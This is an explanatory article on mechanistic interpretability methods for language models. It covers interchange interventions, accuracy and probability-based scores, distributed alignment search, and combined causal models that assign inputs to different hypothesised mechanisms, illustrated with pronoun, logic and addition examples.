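# Explaining language-model behaviour as a mixture of causal mechanisms when no single hypothesis fits

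## How does an interchange intervention test a hypothesis about a language model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Every number inside a language model can be inspected, but a list of billions of numbers explains nothing to a person. Researchers therefore look for a short description of what the network computes, usually starting from a guess. They might guess, for example, that the model adds three numbers by summing two of them and then adding the third, or that it repeats the last name in the text. They usually test the guess by swapping internal states between two runs of the same network and checking whether the output changes as the guess predicts. Often the prediction holds only part of the time. Some researchers have responded by combining several guesses into one model of the network, and whether that is progress depends a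 good deal on what the swap test can establish.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses short passages about two people. In one, a technician thought that "they" had been having a bad day. The next sentence refers to a customer as "she". The passage then returns to the technician, who has completed a repair, and the language model has to fill in the missing pronoun. Nearly any human reader would choose "they".

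Language models are less reliable here and could reach an answer in at least three ways. The model could use the pronoun that the context ties to the technician, "they" (group binding). It could repeat the most recent pronoun, "she" (recency). Or it could use the pronoun that people associate with technicians, "he" (stereotype).

The model's answer alone doesn't show which mechanism produced it, even though each mechanism leads to a different pronoun. A model that answers "they" may have tied the pronoun to the technician, or it may favour the first pronoun in any passage, which is also "they". The model also assigns a probability to every pronoun, for example 50% to "they", 35% to "she" and 15% to "he". To find out where those probabilities come from, we have to interfere with the computation.

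### What there is to swap

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. The running total at a token's position is called the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, it has 768 numbers per token and passes through 12 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, which are raw scores for each token that could come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Trinley and colleagues compare only the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they", because a word like "the" sometimes scores higher than all the pronouns.

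The hypothesis must be as explicit as the network, so it takes the form of a high-level causal model. This is a small set of variables, with a rule for each that sets its value from the values of others. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) uses the sum of three numbers, X, Y and Z, as its running example. One high-level model has an intermediate variable P = X + Y and an output O = P + Z. Another has P = Y + Z and O = X + P. Both always give the right sum, so checking sums cannot distinguish them.

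The two models give different outputs when someone changes P. Suppose the numbers are 2, 3 and 4, and P is set to the value it would have had for 6, 1 and 7. In the model that adds X and Y first, P becomes 7 and the output is 7 + 4 = 11. In the rival, which adds the second and third numbers first, P becomes 8 and the output is 2 + 8 = 10. A hypothesis about an intermediate step is in effect a hypothesis about what happens when that step changes, and one can test this on the network.

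The intervention requires an alignment, which is the claim that a given part of the network's internal state carries a given high-level variable, such as P. An alignment specifies a place (these neurons, at this token, after this layer) and a rule for translating patterns of numbers at that place into values of the variable. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) derives the rule for intermediate variables from the inputs themselves. If the high-level model has P = 7 on some input, then the network's state at that place on that input counts as "7". If two inputs produce the same state there but call for different values of P, the alignment is wrong.

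### One swap, step by step

Suppose the hypothesis for the technician passage is group binding, with one intermediate variable G, the pronoun that the context ties to the person in question, and that the alignment places G in the residual stream at the final token after layer 10. An interchange intervention needs two inputs. The researcher modifies the model's run on the base input, which here is the passage above. The source input supplies the replacement state. In this example, it is the same passage with different pronouns, so that the technician is "she" and the customer is "they".

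1. Run the high-level model on the source. The context ties "she" to the technician, so G = she.
2. Run the high-level model on the base, where G would be "they", but hold G at "she". The output is now "she", and that is the prediction.
3. Run the network on the source and save its residual stream at the final token after layer 10.
4. Run the network on the base up to the same point, overwrite the residual stream there with the saved vector, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
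5. Check whether the network's most probable pronoun is "she".

If the model outputs the pronoun that the hypothesis predicts, the hypothesis has passed one trial. Under the same alignment, the recency hypothesis predicts "they" for this swap, because "they" is the last pronoun in the source passage. The stereotype hypothesis predicts "he", because both passages are about a technician.

With this pair, the network may well have answered "they" on the base input even before the swap, so a "they" afterwards could mean that the swapped vector carried the most recent pronoun or that it carried nothing relevant. Such collisions are hard to avoid with only three pronouns. Trinley and colleagues concluded that no single dataset could distinguish all their mechanisms, so they built three. Collisions are easier to avoid in tasks with more possible answers. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and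 Geiger (2025) ask models questions about lists of people and what they love. With so many names and foods available, they could choose pairs of inputs, which they call "original" and "counterfactual", on which three rival mechanisms and the unmodified run all give different answers.

If swapping a state changes the model's answer, that state plays a part in producing the answer. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read something such as the pronoun off the residual stream, can't show this, because it can find information that plays no part in producing the answer. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) repeats this objection to probes from earlier work.

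### Interchange intervention accuracy

One swap proves little, so researchers run many and count. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. For a high-level model *H* with intermediate variable *X*, a network *N*, an alignment that places *X* in the part Π of the network, and a set *D* of pairs of a base *b* and a source *s*,

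$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{\Pi\leftarrow \Pi(s)}(b) = H_{X\leftarrow X(s)}(b)\,\big].$$

The left-hand term inside the brackets is the network's output on *b* when Π is set to the state it takes on *s*. The right-hand term is the high-level model's output under the corresponding intervention, and the bracket equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they don't. With *n* inputs there are *n*² ordered pairs, too many to test for ordinary text, so *D* is usually a sample of them. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, names IIA as the typical measure of counterfactual faithfulness, which means that the model's behaviour changes as expected when one intervenes on a specific part of the hypothesised mechanism.

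If the base and source are always the same input, every swap replaces a state with itself, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. IIA therefore adds information beyond ordinary accuracy only through pairs in which the two inputs differ.

### A network that is always right and still fails

The 2022 paper by Geiger and colleagues has an example small enough to check by hand. The task is logical AND, which takes two inputs, each True or False, and outputs True only if both are True. The high-level model has two intermediate variables. V1 copies the first input, V2 copies the second, and the output is V1 AND V2.

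The network has two hidden neurons. With True written as 1 and False as 0, the first computes h1 = 0.45 × (first input) + 0.05 × (second input), and the second h2 = 0.05 × (first input) + 0.5 × (second input). The network answers True if h1 + h2 − 1 is above zero. The alignment places V1 in h1 and V2 in h2.

| Input | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 − 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
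| True, False | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| False, True | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| False, False | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |

The network gives the correct output for all four possible inputs. Now we swap V1, with (False, True) as the base and (True, False) as the source. In the high-level model, V1 becomes True and V2 stays True, so the output should be True. In the network, h1 becomes 0.45 and h2 stays at 0.50. The total is 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, so the network outputs False.

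There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, which makes 32 interventions. Six of them fail, so IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. The two small weights of 0.05 cause the failures. The large weights add up to only 0.95, which is below the threshold, and the network gets (True, True) right because each neuron also receives a little of the other input. So h1 isn't the clean copy of the first input that the hypothesis claimed, and no test on ordinary inputs could have revealed this.

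The 81.25% also overstates how well the hypothesis fits. The hypothesis predicts True on eight of the 32 swaps. All six failures are among these eight, and in the other two both base and source are (True, True), so the swap changes nothing. A network that always answered False would match the hypothesis on the other 24 swaps and score 75%.

Geiger and colleagues then apply one step of their own training method, which adjusts a network's weights so that swaps produce the results the high-level model predicts. The 0.45 rises to about 0.50, the 0.5 rises to about 0.55, and the other parameters outside the two small weights shift slightly. The four answers don't change, but IIA rises to 100%. The high-level model is therefore a correct account of the network only after this step, even though the network behaves the same way before and after it.

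### Finding the right place to cut

The alignment was given in that example, but in a real network nobody knows in advance where a variable is represented, and it may not correspond to any particular neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this difficulty with another AND network. Its hidden layer treats the two inputs as a point in the plane and rotates that point by 20 degrees, so each neuron's value depends on both inputs. The network answers True if the two neurons' values add up to more than 1.8, and it is right on all four inputs.

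Swapping the first neuron's value from the source (True, True) into the base (False, True) leaves the neurons at 0.60 and 0.94. Their sum is below the 1.8 needed for True, so the network answers False where the hypothesis predicts True. But if the hidden vectors are first rotated back by 20 degrees, their two coordinates are exactly the two inputs. Swapping the first coordinate and then rotating forward again gives neuron values of 0.60 and 1.28, which is enough for True. Under this alignment, every swap produces the output the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis was correct, and the first test failed because each neuron mixes the two inputs, so swapping one neuron did not swap one input.

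Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that the paper introduces, finds the rotation by training. Write *h_b* and *h_s* for the network's vectors on the base and source inputs, and *R* for a rotation. The intervention rotates both vectors, replaces *k* of the rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates back:

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\big(P_0\,R\,h_b + P_1\,R\,h_s\big)$$

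Here *P*₁ keeps the *k* coordinates meant to carry the high-level variable, and *P*₀ keeps the rest. The network continues its computation from *h*\*, and a loss function compares its output with the output the high-level model predicts for the same swap. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation *R* to reduce the loss, while the network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed.

One test of DAS used a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects match in kind (both pairs equal, or both unequal). The hypothesis was that the network first works out whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. The best alignment found by searching over groups of neurons had an IIA of 0.60, while DAS reached 1.00. For a rival hypothesis, in which the intermediate variable is the identity of the first object, DAS never got much above 0.5, which is about chance on a yes-or-no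 task. The scores call for some caution because they come from the same data that trained the rotation, but the contrast between the hypotheses is clear. Critics of DAS have raised a harder question, which is whether searching for an alignment that makes a hypothesis succeed can itself create the success.

DAS leaves one thing to trial and error, namely *k*, the number of coordinates to swap. For a vector of 1,024 numbers one would in principle repeat the whole search 1,024 times. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step with Boundless DAS. Each rotated coordinate *i* gets a weight between 0 and 1,

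$$M_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-c_1}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{c_2-i}{\beta}\right),$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The weight is near 1 for coordinates between the boundaries *c*₁ and *c*₂ and near 0 outside them. The intervention takes a share *M_i* of coordinate *i* from the source and the remainder from the base. Because the boundaries are soft, gradient descent can move them along with the rotation. The temperature β shrinks towards zero during training, which sharpens the edges, and for the final evaluation the authors round every weight to 0 or 1, so that a coordinate is either swapped whole or left alone.

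Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers had tuned to follow instructions. The rotation matrix alone had 4,096 × 4,096 entries. The task was to answer "yes" if a price fell between two bounds and "no" otherwise, and Alpaca was correct 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues tested four high-level models, each of which solves the task perfectly. One has a Boolean variable for whether the price satisfies the lower bound, and another has a Boolean variable for each bound. Both reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of at least 0.85. The third model measures the price's distance from the midpoint of the interval, and the fourth stores the interval as a single item. Both peaked at around 0.72.

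A score of 0.72 is much less impressive than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1, because it is only about halfway between the floor and the ceiling. The floor is about 0.60, which the midpoint and interval models score with a random rotation in place of the learned one, because many swaps leave the right answer unchanged. The ceiling is roughly Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85, since a network that makes mistakes on plain inputs will also make them after swaps, although Wu and colleagues note that a swap occasionally puts the network in a better state than it was in.

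### Exact and approximate abstraction

Interchange interventions are based on the theory of causal abstraction, which treats the network and the high-level model as two causal models of different sizes and defines when the smaller one is a faithful simplification of the larger. We can intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result into high-level terms, or we can translate the intervention first and run the high-level model with it. The high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network if both procedures give the same result for every input and every intervention that the alignment covers. A single interchange intervention for which the results differ is enough to show that the abstraction is not exact.

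Large networks almost never match a hypothesis exactly, so approximate abstraction measures how closely they match. In their 2025 theory paper, Geiger and colleagues define this measure using a similarity between the two results, a probability distribution over the expected interventions, and a statistic that summarises the similarities. For IIA, similarity is 1 if the outputs are the same and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the average. The score depends on the pairs chosen, so the same hypothesis and network can score differently on another set. The average also doesn't show which swaps failed, so an IIA of 0.8 is about as consistent with a hypothesis that is right for most inputs as with one that is slightly wrong for all of them.

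### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

IIA looks only at the top answer. If a network gives "they" 50% and "she" 35%, IIA registers "they" and drops the rest, and for anyone who suspects that several mechanisms are at work at once, the rest is the interesting part. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore have their high-level model predict a whole probability distribution, and compare it with the network's distribution after the same intervention. Their score is the Jensen-Shannon similarity (JSS). For distributions *P* and *Q* with average *A* = (*P* + *Q*)/2,

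$$\mathrm{JSS}(P,Q) = 1 - \tfrac12\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{A(a)} - \tfrac12\sum_a Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{A(a)}.$$

The two sums measure how far *P* and *Q* each lie from their average, and half of their total is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 to 1, so JSS is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no answer in common.

JSS and IIA can give very different results. Suppose a high-level model gives "they" 55% and "she" 45%, and the network gives them 45% and 55%. The top answers differ, so IIA counts this as a miss, but JSS is 0.993. JSS can also be well above zero when the high-level model is uninformative. If the network gives one pronoun 100% and the high-level model gives all three pronouns equal probability, JSS is still 0.54.

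## What can a partial score mean?

Suppose 70 out of 100 interchange interventions give the output that a hypothesis predicts. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether such a hypothesis is mostly right or could be a completely misleading account of the network. Early work on causal abstraction avoided the question by looking for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeds, but a single failed swap then disqualifies a set. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, offer a rule of thumb. If IIA is near perfect, the hypothesis may already be adequate; if it is at chance, the alignment is probably uninformative; and anything in between needs further investigation.

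Most of the scores for pronouns are partial. When Trinley and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for the best layer for each mechanism, group binding and recency both reached 0.78 and stereotype reached 0.74. These scores add up to 2.30, so they can't be shares of the model's behaviour. Each comes from a separate set of swaps, with its own trained alignment.

### One score, four networks

An invented example shows how little we can conclude from a score of 0.70. A researcher has 100 pairs of passages about a technician and a customer. Every base passage uses "they" for the technician and "she" for the customer, and its source is the same passage with the two pronouns exchanged. After some layer, the researcher replaces the residual stream at the base passage's final token with the one from the source. Group binding predicts "she", the technician's pronoun in the source. The network answers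 "she" for 70 pairs and "they" for 30, so group binding has an IIA of 0.70.

In the 70 successful pairs, the passage introduces the technician and then the customer. The 30 failures all come from longer passages, which mention the customer, then the technician, then the customer again before the sentence with the blank. At least four different networks would produce these results.

One network switches between mechanisms, using group binding when the customer appears once and recency when the customer appears twice. In the longer source passages, the most recent pronoun is "they", and the network answers "they".

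Another network adds the mechanisms' outputs together on every passage. Group binding always adds 2 to the logit of the technician's pronoun. Recency adds 1 to the logit of the most recent pronoun if that pronoun has occurred once, and 3 if it has occurred twice. Binding therefore outweighs recency by 2 to 1 in the shorter passages, but recency outweighs binding by 3 to 2 in the longer ones.

A network that uses neither mechanism could give the same answers. Suppose it repeats the first pronoun in the passage. That pronoun belongs to the technician in the 70 shorter passages, where the answer agrees with binding, and to the customer in the 30 longer ones, where it agrees with recency. A researcher who had considered only binding and recency would see a 70/30 mixture, and a high-level model that switched between the two would fit every swap. Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that, in their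 own work, some other single mechanism might explain pronoun choice as well as their combination does, although they expect it would be harder to interpret.

The hypothesis could also be right and the alignment incomplete. In that case, the network uses group binding on all 100 passages, but only part of the information about the technician's pronoun passes through the swapped vector, and later layers read the rest from earlier tokens. In the longer passages the unswapped part is stronger, so the network keeps the base's answer, "they". This looks like recency only because the source exchanges the two pronouns.

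Three further observations, none of which needs a swap, would distinguish these networks:

| Network | Change the customer's pronoun in the 70 shorter passages | Mention the customer first and the technician last | Run the 30 longer base passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches between binding and recency | Probabilities stay the same | Technician's pronoun | Wrong ("she") |
| Adds binding and recency | Probabilities shift | Technician's pronoun | Wrong ("she") |
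| Repeats the first pronoun | Probabilities stay the same | Customer's pronoun | Wrong ("she") |
| Uses binding, but the swap moves only part of it | Probabilities stay the same | Technician's pronoun | Right ("they") |

The middle column is the hardest to get, because a researcher has to think of trying that order. When it works, it is decisive, because binding and recency both predict the technician's pronoun there and no mixture of the two could produce the customer's. Real networks are unlikely to match one row this closely.

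The last column shows why it matters whether a failed swap changed the answer. In the longer passages, the swap changes the first three networks' answers from "she" to "they", while the network with the incomplete alignment answers "they" before and after the swap. IIA counts all of these as the same failure. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), which examines how multimodal models use spatial facts, counts predicted answers and preserved answers separately. In its main experiment, none of the 384 swaps produced the predicted answer, but the swaps still had some effect.

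Researchers commonly test only inputs that the network answers correctly, but this precaution can remove the evidence altogether. Li and colleagues do this so that a failed swap reflects a flaw in the interpretation and not a mistake at the task. This makes sense when the aim is to explain how the network gets answers right. In the pronoun example, however, it would discard the 30 longer passages for the first three networks, and group binding would score 1.0. In practice, it could discard many inputs, since Llama-3.1-8B chose the right pronoun in only 51.2% of Trinley and colleagues' passages with a sentence about a second person.

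However, mistakes don't always mean that the model used a different mechanism. Wu and colleagues tested their two-boundary hypothesis on 1,000 price questions that Alpaca had answered wrongly, and IIA still reached 0.71. They suggest that Alpaca processes these questions in the same way as those it answers correctly, but narrowly misses the right answer. This is plausible, but an IIA of 0.71 on a yes-or-no task doesn't rule out other explanations.

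Li and colleagues found a real case in which the wrong variable scored well. They trained GPT-2 small to compute (A and B) or C, where A, B and C are each true half the time, and then used DAS to search the network for the final answer. DAS found a place where about 78% of swaps succeeded, but that place carried C, not the final answer. Carrying C is enough to produce a score that high. If C is true in the source, the hypothesis predicts True and the network also outputs True. If C is false, the prediction depends on A and B in the source, while the network's output depends on A and B in the base. "A and B" is true a quarter of the time, so the prediction and the output agree with probability (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 0.625. A place that carried only C would therefore score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 0.81.

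Incomplete alignments are harder to rule out. The AND network with rotated neurons failed its first test for this reason, and a better rotation solved the problem. But Wu and colleagues point out that a network might represent a variable in a highly non-linear way, which a rotation could miss. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that the variable is absent.

Pîslar and colleagues studied GPT-2 small trained to sum three numbers. In the layers between 4 and 11, every hypothesis about partial sums scored between 0 and 1. They concluded from these partial scores that the layers represent different quantities for different inputs. This is the switching explanation, but the layer-by-layer scores would fit the other three explanations equally well.

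### A contribution hidden behind a full score

IIA can also be perfect when a second mechanism affects the logits. Suppose that on every swap the logits are 2 for the pronoun that group binding predicts, 1 for the pronoun that recency predicts and 0 for the third pronoun. A softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The pronoun that binding predicts is always the most probable, so binding has an IIA of 1.0 and recency has an IIA of 0.

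Yet recency affects every answer. Without it, the logits would be 2, 0 and 0, and the pronoun that binding favours would have a probability of 0.79 instead of 0.67. If recency's contribution rose from 1 to 2.1, binding's IIA would drop from 1.0 to 0, even though the network would still add contributions from the same two mechanisms.

IIA counts only top answers. As Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?*, this means IIA cannot detect any further difference in effect once a swap has put the predicted answer ahead.

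*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) deals with the same problem in a different task, choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject. In one experiment, on sentences where the model preferred the wrong form, changing a small part of its internal state reversed that preference in up to 30% of cases. The paper's main results use the probability of error, which can change even when the preferred form stays the same. The paper notes that counting top answers still makes sense, because the ranking determines which form the model predicts.

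In their task about people and what they love, Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged the logits over many swaps and found a separate peak at the answer predicted by each of three mechanisms. A count of top answers would not have shown this. The average can't show whether the peaks occur together on each input, because a network that switched mechanisms from one input to the next would also produce several peaks in the average.

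### How high a useless hypothesis can score

A hypothesis can score well above zero without describing anything in the network, partly because rival hypotheses often make the same prediction. Suppose binding and recency predict the same pronoun in 60 of 100 pairs, and the network uses only recency. Binding then scores 0.60. If it scored 0.70 instead, it would have been right on 10 of the 40 pairs where the two hypotheses differ, assuming all 60 shared predictions were correct.

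Trinley and colleagues warn that two mechanisms can reach similar scores in their layer search because they make the same predictions. In one of their later datasets, this agreement is deliberate. The source passage refers to a technician as "she" and mentions no customer, so "she" is both the pronoun tied to the technician and the most recent pronoun. Any swap that produces "she" counts for both mechanisms, so the dataset can't tell them apart, though it can separate both from stereotype, which predicts "he".

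A swap that changes nothing can also count as a success, because the base may already have the predicted answer. Suppose the network is always right, and the answers to the base and the source are drawn independently, with probability *p_a* for answer *a*. A swap with no effect then succeeds with probability

$$\sum_a p_a^2.$$

For three equally common pronouns, this is 0.33. If the pronouns occur 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, it is 0.46, and a swap that always led to the most common pronoun would score 0.60.

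In one of the controls in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, for example, the model kept its original answer in 111 of 112 swaps with a randomly chosen source. Sixteen of the 112 swaps still counted as hits, so at least 15 hits came from swaps that did not change the answer.

The same problem affects a result from Li and colleagues, who present it as an alignment that captures only part of a variable. They used a variant of DAS to look for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's internal state that encodes a city's language, separately from its country, continent and time zone. IIA was only 14.3% overall, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking cities. Li and colleagues conclude that the alignment captures a few coarse language groups. But when both cities in a swap are English-speaking, the correct answer is still "English", and a swap that carried no information about language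 would also produce that answer. The 98% is therefore weak evidence that the alignment captures any part of the variable.

The simplest remedy is to measure the floor and report it alongside the score. At one layer and token in Alpaca, Wu and colleagues' two-boundary hypothesis scored 0.83 with the learned rotation and 0.53 with a random one. They also compared a result from another check with a dummy that always gives the more common answer, which scored 66%. For the colours in their charts, they rescale IIA so that the random-rotation score becomes 0 and the network's task accuracy becomes 1:

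$$\frac{\mathrm{IIA}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

With a ceiling of 1, an IIA of 0.70 rescales to 0.55 if the floor is 0.33, but only to 0.25 if the floor is 0.60. Rescaling corrects for easy successes, but it doesn't help distinguish the four explanations.

### The floor for probability scores

Comparing whole distributions reveals contributions that IIA misses, but the floor for JSS can be very high and depends on the network's probabilities. A uniform guess over three pronouns scores 0.54 against a network that assigns all its probability to one of them. The network's distribution is 0.585 bits from the average of the two distributions, and the guess is 0.333 bits from it.

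Now suppose the network's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The average is about (0.47, 0.32, 0.22), and the two distances shrink to 0.083 and 0.070 bits. Half their total is 0.076, and the same uniform guess scores about 0.92. A uniform guess scores higher the more evenly the network spreads its probability. This is a problem because probability spread over several answers is one of the main reasons to suspect a mixture.

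The network with logits of 2, 1 and 0 shows how this can distort a comparison:

| High-level model | JSS with the network |
|---|---|
| All three pronouns equally likely | 0.90 |
| Binding, with probability 1 | 0.81 |
| Binding only, adding 2 to the logit | 0.98 |
| Binding adding 2 and recency adding 1 | 1.00 |

The hypothesis that puts all the probability on the pronoun favoured by binding predicts every top answer correctly, but it scores lower than a uniform guess because JSS penalises its certainty. Leaving out recency lowers the score by only 0.02 if binding has the right weight. Small differences near the top of the scale can therefore matter a good deal, and a score of 0.9 can be meaningless.

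Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the established view that a model retrieves an item by its position in the list. Scored as a prediction that puts all the probability on one position, this view averaged 0.44, below the 0.50 average for a uniform guess. Position is still relevant, because the positional mechanism scored between 0.69 and 0.84 without the other mechanisms when its probability was spread over neighbouring positions.

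Trinley and colleagues report JSS values between 0.915 and 0.995 for a combination of their three mechanisms in ten models. They don't report a score for a uniform guess, but their results put a rough upper limit on it. They also fitted a version with group binding alone, which becomes a uniform guess if the weight on binding is zero. If the fitting procedure found the best weight, a uniform guess can't have scored higher than this version. For Qwen2.5-7B, this version scored 0.700, so the combination's 0.915 is a clear improvement on guessing. For OLMo-2-32B, it scored 0.980 and the combination scored 0.991, so a uniform guess could have scored almost as high as the combination.

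## Can a high-level model switch mechanism with the input?

If a network switches between mechanisms, no single mechanism will pass every interchange intervention, but a high-level model that specifies which mechanism applies to each input could. Pîslar and colleagues build such models, which they call combined causal models. These models switch between mechanisms by assigning every possible input to exactly one of them.

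### Subsets without a single failure

The approach grew out of attempts to find the inputs on which one hypothesis holds perfectly. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) studied how the language model BERT judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. For example, "They are holding flowers" implies "they are holding plants", and adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of the implication. Their hypothesis had one intermediate variable, the relation between the two words. They swapped the vector at one place in BERT for every pair among 2,678 examples, about seven million swaps in total, then looked for sets in which every swap gave the answer the hypothesis predicted. The largest they found had 98 examples, less than 4% of the total.

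Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, did the same for a harder inference task, with 1,000 examples and a million ordered pairs. They treated each example as a point and joined two points only if the swaps in both directions succeeded. A set of examples with no failed swaps is then a clique, meaning that every point is joined to every other. Both papers also required a clique to include at least one swap that changed the answer. Otherwise, a set of examples that all share the same value of the variable would pass at any place in the network, even one that has no effect on the answer.

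Requiring every swap within a subset to succeed can exclude many inputs even when few swaps fail. Suppose 100 inputs form 50 pairs, and one swap fails within each pair while the other 9,850 swaps succeed. IIA is 99.5%, but a perfect subset can contain only one input from each pair, so it covers at most half the inputs. The 2020 paper also noted that BERT might store the variable in different places for different inputs, in which case a search at one place would miss many of the successes.

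### How the combined model works

Pîslar's method relaxes the standard and gives the leftover inputs to other hypotheses. It starts from several causal models with the same inputs and outputs but different intermediate variables, and divides the possible inputs into cells Δ₁, …, Δₖ, one for each model. If an intermediate variable *V* comes from model *j*, its rule in the combined model is

$$F^{*}_{V} = \begin{cases} F^{\,j}_{V} & \text{if the input is in } \Delta_j\\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

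Here *F*ʲ is model *j*'s rule for *V*, and ∅ is a null value meaning that the variable is inactive. The output follows the rule of the model assigned to the cell.

Pîslar and colleagues illustrate this with the sum of three numbers from 1 to 10, where the size of X determines the mechanism:

| Cell | Active variable | Output |
|---|---|---|
| X is 3 or less | P_XY = X + Y | P_XY + Z |
| X is 4, 5 or 6 | P_YZ = Y + Z | X + P_YZ |
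| X is 7 or more | P_XYZ = X + Y + Z | P_XYZ |

For the input 2, 5, 1, only P_XY is active. It equals 7, and the output is 7 + 1 = 8. For 5, 3, 4, only P_YZ is active. It also equals 7, but the output is 5 + 7 = 12. The boundaries at 3 and 6 are invented for this example.

The last row is the trivial model. Its intermediate variable already holds the complete sum, and the output copies it. This fits any network that adds correctly, as long as the swap moves everything that determines the answer, so it leaves the network a black box. Pîslar and her co-authors use it for inputs that no better hypothesis can explain, and define the strength of a combined model as the share of inputs outside the trivial cell:

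$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{trivial}}|}{|\text{all inputs}|}.$$

In the example, the trivial cell has 400 of the 1,000 inputs, so strength is 0.6.

Strength trades off against faithfulness. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect IIA but zero strength, while using a single non-trivial model throughout gives a strength of 1 and that model's IIA over all inputs. The researcher sets a minimum IIA, λ, and the method looks for the partition with the greatest strength that reaches it.

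### Assigning the inputs

The assignment uses one evaluation graph for each non-trivial model, with every possible input as a node. Two inputs allow two swaps, since either can be the base. The edge between them has a weight of 1 if both swaps give the predicted output, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The average weight over all pairs in a set of inputs is the model's IIA on that set.

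Checking every possible partition would take far too long, so the algorithm is greedy, which means that it makes the best choice available at each step and never revisits it:

1. For each model, sort the unassigned inputs by degree, from the best connected to the worst.
2. Go down the list and add each input to the model's set if the average weight stays at or above λ. Skip it otherwise.
3. Give the largest of these sets to its model as a cell.
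4. Repeat with the inputs that remain, until no model can take any more.
5. Leave the rest to the trivial model.

These steps follow the pseudocode. The paper's worked example differs slightly by starting with the graph that has the highest overall IIA.

A run by hand needs only five inputs, A to E, and two hypotheses about addition. The weights below are invented:

| Hypothesis | AB | AC | AD | AE | BC | BD | BE | CD | CE | DE |
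|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X + Y first | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Y + Z first | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Over all ten pairs, "X + Y first" has an IIA of 0.55 and "Y + Z first" has an IIA of 0.25, so both look like poor hypotheses.

In this example, λ is 1 and an input's degree is the total weight of its edges. For "X + Y first", the algorithm considers the inputs in the order C, A, B, D, E. It adds C, A and B because all three edges between them have weight 1. It skips D, whose edges to those inputs have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, because adding it would lower the average to 5/6. It also skips E, which would lower the average to 3.5/6. For "Y + Z first", the order is D, E, A, B, C, and the algorithm keeps only D and E. It then chooses the larger of the two sets, so A, B and C are assigned to "X + Y first".

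D and E remain. The edge between them has weight 0 under "X + Y first" and 1 under "Y + Z first", so both go to "Y + Z first". The combined model now has an IIA of 1 and a strength of 1, although its two hypotheses scored 0.55 and 0.25.

Lowering λ to 0.8 reduces strength from 1 to 0.8. D can now join A, B and C, because 5/6 is above the threshold. That leaves E with no partner for a swap, so E goes to the trivial model. The earlier partition would still satisfy the lower threshold, but the greedy algorithm chooses a larger first cell instead.

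### Adding three numbers

Pîslar and colleagues applied DAS to their version of GPT-2 small, which had learned to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, perfectly. They found a 256-dimensional subspace for each hypothesis at each layer. Three of the hypotheses store one of the numbers separately, three store the sum of a pair, and the trivial model stores the sum of all three.

Up to layer 4, each number can be swapped separately with high accuracy. After that, the scores for separate numbers decline gradually, and by layer 11 only the trivial model still fits. In the layers between, the best non-trivial hypotheses are that GPT-2 has already added X and Y and that Z is still separate. These are compatible, since each describes a different part of the same state. Pîslar and her co-authors think GPT-2 adds X and Y first because, when it processes Y, it can attend to X but not to Z, which comes later.

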